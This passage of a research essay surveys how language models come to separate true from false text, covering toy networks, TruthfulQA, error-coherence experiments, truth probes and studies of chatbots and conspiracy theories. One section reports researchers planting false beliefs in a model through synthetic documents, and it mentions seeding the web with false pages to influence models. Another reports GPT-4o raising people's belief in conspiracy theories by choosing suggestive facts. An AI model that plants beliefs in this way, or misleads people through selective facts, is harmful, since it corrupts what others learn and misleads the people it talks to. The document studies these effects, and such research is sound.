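Normalisation also makes the difference between true and false texts easy to detect. As an invented example, suppose that one number in the vector is always 1, and that the vector's length is 1.4 after a correct attribute and 2.4 after a wrong one. Rescaling the vector to length 1 turns that number into 0.71 in the first case and 0.42 in the second, so a simple threshold separates them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a linear classifier, which adds up weighted numbers and applies a threshold, can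 separate true texts from false ones using the network's output at the first attribute if that output is normalised, but not otherwise.

The cancellation works only if the network can already predict the correct attribute, which helps explain the order in which it learned. The researchers trained every part of a one-layer network on 512 subjects, with ρ set to 0.99. Within 1,000 batches of training examples, it had memorised the correct attributes and gave them a probability of around 1, even in false texts. The linear signal for truth emerged abruptly, but only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network began to give the correct attributes a lower probability in false texts.

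The signal took longer to emerge when they raised ρ to 0.999, and it never emerged when they raised ρ to 1, so that every text was true. A model may need to see some falsehoods to learn the difference, which is another reason to share Brette's doubts about leaving conspiracy theories out of the training text. The evidence is mixed, though, because a simpler network that couldn't change which earlier tokens it attended to did learn the signal from true texts alone.

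### From the toy network to real models

Small transformers went through much the same sequence when the researchers trained them on pairs of ordinary English sentences that were either both true or both false. They trained each model on only one kind of fact, such as where people worked, so the experiment doesn't show whether a signal learned from workplaces would also work for birthplaces.

Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model that Meta released in 2024, learned from ordinary text without any such arrangement. Ravfogel and colleagues gave it sentences about which languages people speak and measured the probability it assigned to the correct answer. That probability was 4.55 times as high after two true sentences as after two false ones. When they shifted the model's internal activity in the direction that distinguishes true sentences from false ones, the correct answer tended to become more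 likely, even after false sentences. The internal signal therefore seems to affect the model's predictions.

The drop fits the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, but the surprising endings of the earlier sentences may instead have lowered the model's confidence in its usual answers. In the toy network the two explanations are equivalent, because a false attribute is one that the network did not predict.

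The researchers also examined Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers saved copies of it throughout training. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000, the share of facts it completed correctly rose from 24% to 88%. Over the same period, a linear classifier became better at telling from the model's activity whether the preceding text was true, with its score rising from 0.59 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Memorisation still came first, but the two developments overlapped far more than in the toy network. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation created the signal in this model. They present the toy network as one way a signal for truth can arise, and larger models probably have others.

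### Good predictions of bad text

A model can lower its loss on false text only by predicting that text better. In the two-source example, a model that has read two false claims should assign a 69% probability to the next claim being false. Ravfogel and colleagues make the same point about a page that calls the moon landing a hoax. A model that recognises this claim as false can assign a higher probability to the page later calling the Earth flat. The ability to recognise false claims, which would let a base model reject conspiracy theories, therefore also helps it write them.

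Joshi and colleagues found signs of this inside their arithmetic models. They trained classifiers to read an answer from a model's internal activity just before it answered. When the model was imitating the most truthful of the new agents, the classifiers could read the truthful answer 100% of the time and the untruthful one 79% of the time. For the least truthful agent, the figures were 93% and 96%. Control classifiers, which tried to read the answer to an unrelated operation, were never more than 48% accurate. The model seems to have computed both answers and then output the one that matched the agent. If large base models work in a similar way, they may give a false answer even when they have computed the true one.

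### Which cluster is the true one?

In the two-source example, we can replace "true" with "A" and "false" with "B" without changing any of the numbers. On 80% of pages, 95% of claims are A, and on the other 20% of pages, 30% are A. A model can learn to sort the claims without learning that A means true. If 95% of the claims on the common kind of page were false instead, and 30% of those on the rarer kind, sorting them would reduce the model's loss by exactly as much, but A would mean false. Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic has the same symmetry because they chose the true meaning of each operation at random, so nothing in the equations could show which meaning was the true one.

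Something other than the reward for separating the clusters must therefore break the symmetry between them. The simplest candidate is frequency. If most pages are reliable, the larger cluster is the true one. Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model defines the "true" attribute as the one that appears most often with a subject. They chose the false attributes at random, so errors rarely matched one another. Conspiracy theorists often agree with one another, and experiments on coherent errors test how much difference this makes.

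A model might also use consistency with other text to separate reliable text from unreliable text. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained an existing model, LLaMA-2-7B, on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each biography appeared equally often in two conflicting versions, one in the style of a newspaper and the other in the style of a novel. After this training, the model gave the newspaper version a higher probability in 63.9% of comparisons. In similar tests, the figure was 60.7% for newspapers over social media and 59.5% for good spelling over bad. Since the people were invented, neither version was true, and the model must have acquired these preferences in its earlier training.

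These preferences were easy to change. In further experiments, Li and colleagues added texts in a neutral style that supported some of the biographies. When the newspaper and novel versions had equal support, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When the novel versions had nine times as many supporting texts as the newspaper versions, the model came to prefer novels, even for people whom none of the supporting texts mentioned. The model apparently preferred a style because texts in that style agreed with the majority of other text.

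Repetition can have a similar effect when the conflicting claims are in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models and found that they preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference.

Agreement with other text would be a better guide if some of that text depended on observations as well as opinions. For example, people can check tables of sunset times against the sky, and a model that has learned that the Earth is round should predict them more easily than one that has learned that it is flat. Using information from round-Earth pages should therefore help the model predict these tables, however many of those pages there are.

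Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested a simple version of this idea in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a model on statements about who each alias stood for. Each statement began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Statements with the first tag agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training text. For example, if a statement with this tag identified an alias as Cleopatra, the answer to a question about what that person did was "queen". Statements with the second tag disagreed with the answers. The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, without any questions and answers. When they asked about these aliases, the model relied more on the statements with the first tag.

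The model had therefore treated new claims as reliable even though it had no way of checking them. The effect was small, however, and was first noticeable in a model with a billion parameters. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model also did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one, which is hard to explain. "Reliable" meant only that a source's statements helped to predict other text. If all the answers had been wrong, the same training would have taught the model to rely on the source that agreed with them.

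Post-training can also break the symmetry, and it may need very few examples if the model has already formed the two clusters. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions, then tested it on 164 others whose answers didn't depend on the same facts. The share of answers that the automatic judge rated truthful rose from 39% to 74%. Using 20% of the questions for training worked as well as using 80%. Training on untruthful answers instead cut the share to 10%. Joshi and colleagues also suggest that pretraining text may already contain a few useful labels, from fact-checking websites.

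Some of the improvement may be specific to TruthfulQA, where many questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful training raised the share of truthful answers only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Untruthful training still lowered it to 31%.

The truthful persona would do little to help a model recognise a discovery, even if the model adopted it reliably. A model can use a claim's source to estimate how often claims from that source are right. If it writes all 1,001 conjectures in the same careful mathematical style, that estimate is the same for all of them. The persona could even mislead the model about a claim that contradicts the experts, as continental drift once did. To pick out the correct conjecture, the model needs evidence about the conjecture itself, such as whether it fits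 with other facts the model has learned.

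## When do conspiracy theories and other falsehoods in the training text prevail?

Learning which pages are reliable protects a model only from falsehoods confined to unreliable pages, and many falsehoods also appear on reliable ones. A careful magazine may mention in passing that people use only a tenth of their brains, and on some subjects the wrong answer is the most common one. A model that predicted such text perfectly would repeat the mistake.

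In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high probability in the text a model learned from. Other errors are ordinary failures to learn. For example, GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, when the correct answer is 152,643. People don't write that, so a model that fitted its training text better would be less likely to write it. But a better fit makes imitative falsehoods more likely. Larger models fit their training text better, so they should do worse on questions that people often get wrong.

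### A test on which larger models did worse

To test this, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. They tried their first batch on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them on the model. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" was always truthful.

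The best-performing model was the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access and about two minutes per question. Only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

Within each family of models, the larger ones were generally less truthful. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The smaller models did better partly because their answers were less informative. But the larger models also did worse when the researchers supplied true and false answers and compared the probabilities the models gave them, a test in which saying less could not help.

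The researchers had kept questions that GPT-3 got wrong, so the trend might have come from odd wording that happened to confuse it. Three checks made this less likely. GPT-Neo/J, a model family not used to select the questions, showed the same trend. Paraphrasing the questions changed the scores little. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn a question about a misconception into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones.

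These results are mostly about pretraining, and about models from 2021 or earlier. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current assistants come close to the human score on a version of the test that the original team reissued in 2025. It is hard to say how much of this improvement is real. The team reissued the test because other researchers found that a small classifier could score well on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, partly by picking the odd one out. The new version pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer. Namjoo and colleagues gave a simple classifier six facts about the wording of each answer, including its length and its number of negative words, but not the question. The classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, and 62.5% without the count of negative words.

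The right answer is so often "no" that negative words are a natural clue, but a model that had only learned to contradict the question would do well too. Some models may also have seen the answers, since *BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of multiple-choice tests, found 47% of its sample of TruthfulQA questions online. Leaving out such questions didn't change the models' ranking in the audit, but all their scores could still be too high. A high score today is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises misconceptions and no evidence that pretraining has stopped teaching them.

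### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Nobody knows how often each of TruthfulQA's misconceptions appears in a model's training text, so the test can't show whether frequency alone makes a falsehood prevail. Konstantin Krestnikov controlled the frequency in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. His main set of texts contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version, while in the other a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

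He compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of every wrong solution that his program could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong)).

Suppose a problem appears once with the correct answer, 56, and once with a wrong answer, 54, and the program could have produced eleven other wrong answers. A model that reproduces frequencies gives 56 a probability of 50%. If it hasn't retained which wrong answer appeared, it may spread the other 50% over all twelve wrong answers, but 56 still gets 50%. If a model gives 56 more than that, frequency doesn't explain its preference for the correct answer.

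The correct solution's share against random errors was 59.0% in models with 86 million parameters, and 59.4% at the same size on a second set of texts. On the main set, the share was below 50% in smaller models. The smallest models gave a good deal of probability to wrong answers even after training on text without errors, so a share below 50% doesn't mean that smaller models preferred errors. On the second set, the preference for correct solutions was already visible at 12 million parameters.

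The preference persisted when errors outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct one 20%, but the 86-million-parameter models gave it 36.1%.

The correct solution had no advantage at any size over one that followed a coherent false rule. Its share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, and most of the shortfall arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter, which makes any text more probable. The same thing happened when Krestnikov mixed Wikipedia paragraphs with copies that consistently swapped names, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of comparisons.

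The models' preference then depended on frequency. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. The type of error also affected what the models wrote. At the largest of the four main sizes, models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, while models trained on the false rules solved 35.5%.

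Compression is a possible explanation for this, because a false rule is as compact as a true one, while random errors have to be memorised one by one. It remains in Krestnikov's title and as his reason for trying the experiments, but he has withdrawn his claim that models filter a false system more strongly the longer its description is. His main evidence had been that going from one false rule to two raised the correct solution's success in pairwise comparisons from 47% to 79%. The correct solution's share of the total probability hardly moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%, because the two false answers had split the probability that a single one received before. In a second experiment, a single false rule used an increasingly long table of numbers. The correct solution gained on the particular error in the text, but not on all the possible errors together. Krestnikov has also withdrawn claims that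 coherent errors beat correct solutions and that the preference against random errors exists at every size.

Whether the model could predict the error did make a difference. In a further experiment, the false answer to a multiplication problem was the correct product plus one of ten numbers from a list, chosen according to the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem. For example, the rule might add 5 whenever that digit was 2. The model could learn this rule. In other versions, the errors were random or depended on the problem in a way that the model never managed to learn. The table gives the results for models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters.

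| Errors in the training text | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| None | 96–99% |
| Random | 55–57% |
| Determined by the problem, but never learned | 53–56% |
| One coherent rule | 49–51% |
| Determined by a digit, and learnable | 43–45% |

The last row is less alarming than it looks. In models with 474 million parameters, the correct answer still got 65% of the probability when compared only with the false answer that the rule produced. The learnable errors may have made the models less sure of the correct answer without making them adopt the false system, but Krestnikov's saved data isn't enough to tell whether that happened.

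The finding about coherent rules has one exception. When the false rule added the same constant to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct, the correct answer's share was 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter models and higher in the smallest models. He has no measured explanation for this, so it remains unclear which properties of a false rule let it survive.

These results come from one researcher, who used one family of mathematical texts and models far smaller than the ones people use. He says the results don't show anything about those models. The larger models in the study also trained only briefly, and one with an older design showed barely any preference for correct text over random errors. Still, the central contrast recurred across several model sizes and texts, and it counts against the expectation that pretraining automatically favours truth.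 A model could learn a false system as readily as a true one if both were equally common, equally regular and cut off from other evidence.

### How coherent is a conspiracy theory?

Real conspiracy theories are seldom cut off in this way. They are also less consistent with one another than answers that follow a false rule of arithmetic. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) points out that there are many incompatible theories about who killed President Kennedy. A model trained on all of them might divide its probability between the CIA, the Mafia and several other suspects. Lee Harvey Oswald could then be its most likely answer even if most of the text blamed somebody else.

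A false rule in Krestnikov's texts also contradicted nothing except the correct solutions. A flat Earth, by contrast, contradicts sunset tables, flight times and much else that a model has to predict. Such contradictions offer less protection against conspiracy theories about Kennedy's assassination, because fewer everyday facts depend on who fired at him.

Well-known conspiracy theories also attract debunkings, so their names often appear next to reasons for rejecting them. Many ordinary misconceptions go undebunked, and sensible people repeat them. Misconceptions are therefore likely to give models more trouble, as they did for an early assistant. In *Reliability Check*, Khatun and Brown (2023) gave an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series statements of several kinds and asked in four ways whether they were true. Its answers conflicted with the accepted truth 4.8% of the time for conspiracy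 theories and 26% of the time for misconceptions. For example, it always agreed that astronauts seem weightless because they are too far from Earth for gravity to matter.

The wording of the question also mattered. When Khatun and Brown asked "Is this true?", the model got 12 of 162 conspiracy statements wrong. When they addressed it as a rational being who believes in scientific knowledge, it got 4 wrong. For misconceptions, the same change reduced the errors only from 29 to 24 out of 98. A request for scientific knowledge presumably helps less with mistakes that scientifically minded people also make. But the model had already been post-trained, and Khatun and Brown suspect that human feedback had taught it to reject sensitive claims in particular. The comparison can't separate the effect of that feedback from what the model learned in pretraining.

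### Counting and filtering

We have only indirect figures for how much of the training text promotes conspiracy theories. Most developers start from Common Crawl, a public collection of more than 300 billion web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains that it leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media. *A Golden Age* (2023), a study of links between websites, collected pages from 755 conspiracy-theory sites and found that 309 particularly small ones were missing from Common Crawl. We can't work out the share of text from the number of sites, or infer from a site's size how often its claims appear elsewhere, whether in agreement or in ridicule.

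Developers then discard most of what they have collected. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that filtering cut GPT-3's Common Crawl data from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, or little more than 1%. The filters mainly target duplicates, stray computer code, and pages such as pornography and forums full of hate speech, though some of these get through. These filters don't test whether a page is true, so a flat-earth essay in good English can pass them.

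A filter for conspiracy theories would probably help most where a coherent falsehood is common. In Krestnikov's experiments, a modest change in the proportions of competing systems in the training text determined which one the model favoured. Filtering would do less about misconceptions, which appear in single sentences on otherwise good pages. A filter that searched for the names of theories would also remove the pages that debunk them. The text with the fewest falsehoods may not produce the model that best tells truth from falsehood, since some of Ravfogel and colleagues' toy networks learned no signal for truth without false examples. Only an experiment that filtered a large model's training text could settle that.

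### Planting a falsehood

Some researchers have instead added false text on purpose. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, wrote a detailed description of a world in which a false claim was true, including background and consequences. A language model turned this into tens of thousands of varied documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. For most of the claims they tested, the researchers then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant model from Meta, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

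One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The trained model repeated the claim and used the false temperature when writing software for an oven. The claim also affected its answers to questions about bakery safety and equipment costs. Slocum and colleagues told trained models that their recent training had included something false and that they should answer from first principles, but for most kinds of claim this made only a slight difference. The models also usually stuck to the false claims when another model spent four turns of conversation pointing out contradictions.

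Letting a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, reason for up to about 1,200 tokens also had a negligible effect on six planted claims. In one case the model recalled that 350°F was common advice, considered both that and the planted 450°F, and chose 450°F. Comparing candidates looked like evaluation in the coffee-bean riddle, but it is of little use if the model compares them using the planted claim.

The training was less successful with claims that contradicted basic knowledge. After training on the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, a model used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text stating the false law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the error. This supports the idea that conflict with other facts protects a model, but the protection is incomplete, since the model identified the error only when asked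 to look for one.

The study is a fairly close match for a coherent falsehood in natural text, because each planted claim came with a consistent story and no debunkings. But it doesn't test pretraining, because the researchers altered a finished assistant, and half of the documents in its new training text supported a single claim. Somebody who wanted to influence future models could publish similar pages on the open web, but these would be a far smaller share of the training text. For example, 40,000 documents of 500 tokens each would make up one millionth of a training text of 20 trillion tokens, a size near the top of the usual range. They might still matter on an obscure subject that nobody else had written about, because their effect there depends on the falsehood's share of the text on that subject.

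A network of false pages could also reach an assistant through web search, which would put the claim in its prompt without any training. Slocum and colleagues found that a convincing prompt could make a model use a false claim in its work, but that the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Training can narrow the gap between claims read in a prompt and claims learned in training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models that learned to treat marked claims in a prompt more like facts from pretraining. The results came close to those of separate training on some tests and fell short on others. An ordinary assistant should be easier to correct about a falsehood it found by searching than about one it absorbed in training, provided that somebody challenges it.

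### What chatbots do with conspiracy theories

A deployed chatbot's answer about a conspiracy theory depends on its pretraining, its post-training, the developer's instructions and sometimes a web search. In late 2024, FitzGerald and colleagues asked seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories, posing as a casually curious user. Five were at least 15 years old, and four concerned recent news.

All of the chatbots tended to describe the chemtrail theory as a conspiracy theory and answer it with facts. They countered it in 78% of replies to leading questions, such as why chemtrails are so harmful, and 73% of replies to neutral ones. These figures cover only single replies, and the chatbots might have countered the theory less often if a user had kept pressing.

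The exceptions reflect the developers' choices more than the training text. Google's Gemini often refused to discuss politics at all. Grok-2 Mini's "Fun Mode" regularly treated both sides as equally credible and recommended websites that promoted the theories, while the ordinary version more often gave factual corrections. The two modes presumably used the same model, in which case pretraining can't explain the difference. Companies don't publish their safeguard rules in detail, but judging from the replies, FitzGerald and colleagues think the companies built them around particular topics, especially racism and national traumas.

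The chatbots most often stayed neutral and offered competing theories on Kennedy's assassination. That could reflect decades of speculation in the training text, weak safeguards, or questions about the assassination that are still open. More surprisingly, the chatbots did well on the weeks-old claim that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton. Their pretraining text probably didn't include debunkings of that claim. They may have found some by searching, or used what they had learned about hurricanes and older claims of weather control.

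A chatbot that rejects a conspiracy theory by default may still argue for it on request. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to argue either for or against the theory, and measured each person's belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A different model with web access rated the accuracy of GPT-4o's claims, also from 0 to 100.

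| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief after arguing against | Change in belief after arguing for | Accuracy when arguing against | Accuracy when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.7 | 79 | 70 |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 | 89 | 77 |
| Standard, with an instruction to be accurate | −11.2 | +4.8 | 91 | 90 |

OpenAI's own safeguards made hardly any difference, and without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o could raise participants' belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it could lower it. Participants rated its arguments for the theories as somewhat stronger than its arguments against them. So whatever GPT-4o had learned about which claims were true, it could still argue for false ones when instructed to, much like a base model continuing a page from a conspiracy forum.

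The instruction to be accurate is better evidence that the model could tell true claims from false ones. The instruction didn't specify which claims were false, yet GPT-4o's accuracy rating when arguing for a theory rose from 77 to 90. In about 15% of these conversations, the model failed to make the case as instructed, and in many of those it began by supporting the theory but argued against it as the model brought in the facts. Costello and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o had known which false claims to avoid. That seems reasonable for famous theories, where the model could learn from many debunkings, but a new claim has none. The automatic ratings also measure agreement with sources on the web, so a true claim that those sources rejected would have scored badly.

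Even with the instruction, the conversations raised belief by 4.8 points on average, and by 8.2 points among the most accurate quarter. The model could use individually mostly accurate statements to imply a false conclusion, by choosing suggestive facts, leaving out their context and presenting them together.

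## Is there a signal inside the model that tracks truth?

A chatbot's output depends heavily on its instructions, as GPT-4o's arguments for conspiracy theories showed. Researchers have therefore used truth probes to look for signs of truth in a model's internal activity. Many studies have found a signal that separates true statements from false ones, but researchers still disagree about what it tracks.

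### Building a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, built their probes in a fairly standard way. They took 1,594 labelled statements, half true and half false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They ran each one through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small assistant model, and recorded its activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. This model has 32 layers, and each produces 4,096 numbers at every position. They used the numbers at the final full stop, where the network can combine information from the whole sentence.

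The next step is to fit a direction that separates the two groups. The simplest formula is the difference of means:

d = (average activation of true statements) − (average activation of false statements).

A new statement with activation h then gets the score d · h, found by multiplying the matching numbers in d and h and adding the results. If the two groups are the same size and the researchers first subtract the overall average from every activation, zero lies halfway between the groups' average scores. A positive score then counts as "true" and a negative one as "false".

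Suppose an activation contains only two numbers, which average (3, 1) for true statements and (−3, −1) for false ones. The direction d is (6, 2). A new statement with the activation (2, −1) scores 6 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 10, so the probe classifies it as true. One with the activation (−1, 2) scores −2, so the probe classifies it as false.

Poulis and colleagues instead used logistic regression, which adjusts the direction to fit the labels and converts each score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). In tests reported in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression was more accurate than the difference of means, though both worked reasonably well.

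The last step is to test the probe on statements it was not fitted to. Poulis and colleagues set aside 30% of each dataset for this. Success on new cities may only show that the probe has learned something about geography, so they also tested it on other kinds of statement. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 for a probe that ranks every pair the wrong way round.

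Even a probe that passes these tests may not be detecting truth. As with the capital of Australia, the correct answer about Paris is also widely accepted, appears often in text, and is the answer the model would give if asked. The probe could be detecting any of these properties.

### Early probes and their critics

Labels come from people, so a probe fitted to labels could learn what people think. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth without labels. They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. If a probe gives these the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, the two should sum to one, because exactly one of the statements is true. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, looks for a direction that minimises the average of

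(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises inconsistent probabilities. Without the second, a probe could satisfy the condition by giving every statement 0.5. The second term gives that answer a penalty of 0.25 per pair, compared with 0.01 for a confident 0.9 and 0.1.

This loss has the same symmetry as the two kinds of web page, since a probe that got every answer backwards would have exactly the same loss. Popular opinion would also pass the consistency test, because if most people would accept the "yes" statement, most would reject the "no" statement. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method first removes the difference between the "yes" and "no" wording, then assumes that the most prominent difference left is the model's knowledge, though it may be something else.

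Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, returned to using labelled statements and took the difference between the mean activations for true and false ones. They reported that directions fitted to one topic also worked on others, including negated statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked these results by training a classifier on the wording alone. After training on statements about cities, with and without "not", that classifier got only 50% right on negated statements about Spanish translations. The published probes got 96% right on the same statements in Llama-2-13B and 99% in Llama-2-70B, so they must have used something beyond the wording.

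Probes also did badly when they were fitted to statements that one number is larger than another and tested on "smaller than" statements. They got only 7% right in the 13B model, which is much worse than guessing, and 55% in the 70B model. The 13B model's probe had presumably detected something like whether the first number was larger, which makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false. The classifier that used only the wording got every "smaller than" statement wrong.

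These directions also seem to affect what a model does. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that Marks and Tegmark could make a model more likely to call a false statement true by changing its activations, and that the difference of means worked best. The model therefore probably uses these directions when it judges whether a statement is true, but its judgment could still rest on consensus or plausibility.

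Levinstein and Herrmann, the main critics of the early probes, found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024) that the probes failed on negated statements, in some cases even after training that included negations. They also objected that a probe may detect any property that correlates with truth in its training set, such as being commonly believed. Better training helps with negation. A later probe by Bürger and colleagues (2024), fitted to both affirmative and negated statements, reached 94% accuracy on clear truths and lies in Llama-3-8B, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). This result doesn't show whether the probe detects truth or common belief, because the clearest truths are also the most widely believed.

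### Simple facts and longer calculations

A probe's accuracy depends heavily on which layer it reads. Poulis and colleagues fitted a separate probe at every layer, and from layer 4 onwards the probes classified simple statements about cities almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes misclassified nearly all negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." In the middle layers, they classified both kinds correctly.

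The two-number example can show how this happens. Suppose that "not" reverses the sign of the second number but leaves the first alone. In an early layer, true statements without "not" might average (1, 3) and false ones (−1, −3), so d is (2, 6). A true negated statement, at (1, −3), then scores 2 − 18 = −16, and the probe classifies it as false. In a middle layer the averages might be (3, 1) and (−3, −1), as before. The true negated statement is now at (3, −1) and scores 18 − 2 = 16, so the probe classifies it correctly even though its training data contained no negated statements.

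The measurements are consistent with this. At layer 7, the signal that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the signal that doesn't reverse accounted for about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the signal that doesn't reverse dominated in the middle layers after that. The early signal may reflect little more than whether the two names belong together. Paris and Australia don't, whether or not the sentence contains "not", so a probe in an early layer tracks a crude sort of plausibility.

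The stable signal held for some new sentences. A probe fitted to single facts also worked on sentences that joined two of them, such as one placing Paris in France and Dortmund in Germany, though few of those exact sentences can have appeared in the training text. Probes did much worse when the model had to count, as with the claim that exactly two of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany. On such five-city lists, a probe fitted to them reached an AUROC of 0.82, and one fitted to two-city lists reached only 0.57. Performance began to fall at three cities. The individual facts were as familiar as before, so the model presumably lacked the count.

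Arithmetic gave a similar result. The wrong answers were within 10 of the right ones, so they weren't obviously absurd. A probe fitted to equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, worked well on other such equations. It also transferred to the simple statements about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25. This is some of the best evidence for a general signal, since it is hard to think of a superficial feature that correct equations share with true statements about cities.

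The signal was weaker for equations with two or three operations. A probe fitted to two-operation equations scored below 0.65 on three-operation ones. When the prompt included a question about whether the equation was correct, even a probe fitted to three-operation equations reached only 0.59 on new three-operation equations.

The models in this study had at most 9 billion parameters and had to process each statement without writing out any working. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could have answered correctly, and they probed the models only at the last position in the text. A larger model that had worked through the equation might well show a clearer signal. But if the signal appears only after the model has done the calculation, a probe can't replace the calculation.

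Models also don't have a single truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the direction they found was almost at right angles to the one they found without the question. Truth directions do seem to survive post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that a probe fitted to one worked about as well on the other. Pretraining therefore already gives a model something that separates true from false statements, at least for familiar facts, which counts against step 5 of the sceptical argument.

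### Claims that people used to believe

One way to separate truth from consensus is to use claims on which opinion has changed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* used two kinds of false claims on the same topics. People of some past era would have accepted the first kind, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves, and rejected the second. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin, and used 120 claims of each kind for each character.

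Researchers fitted a truth probe to 800 true and 800 false statements and set its scale so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. After they trained the model on 300 answers in a character's voice, it spoke convincingly as that character. Yet the probe's score for claims that are false today but that the character would have believed rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. Claims that are true today and that the character would also have believed scored 0.86. So the signal mostly didn't follow what the model was saying in its role.

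The role-play training accounts for only a small part of the 0.43, since these claims already scored more than a third of the way from false to true before it. Past consensus probably doesn't explain the rest, because false claims that people of the era would have rejected scored about as high. The probe's scale came from simple factual statements, whereas both sets of historical claims were plausible-sounding falsehoods about less familiar matters. The score therefore seems to reflect plausibility or uncertainty as well as truth.

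The score was somewhat related to whether the model defended false claims it had just made in character. When the researchers challenged these claims, the model defended about 27% of them at one standard deviation above the average score, and about 7% at one standard deviation below. But the correlation within each character was weak, averaging 0.21.

This experiment can rule out the consensus of Darwin's time as the main thing the probe detects, but not today's consensus, because Llama was trained on modern text in which nearly everyone who mentions the ether rejects it.

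### Invented worlds

If the signal followed the facts themselves, training a model on false documents shouldn't move it. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested this in *Social Priors* using four incompatible accounts of why people use AI assistants: to help others, to exploit others, to advance themselves legitimately, or simply to get a task done. They wrote over 12,000 synthetic documents for each account, based on the same 1,625 scenarios, and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B on each set. Before this training, they fitted their truth probe on the original model using statements about cities and Spanish translations, and they left the probe unchanged afterwards.

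In every copy, the probe scored the account from that copy's own documents as truer than the other three. This also held when the researchers negated the claims, so the probe wasn't just responding to familiar words. At most one of the accounts can describe the main motive of real users, so in at least three copies the signal followed the documents and favoured a falsehood.

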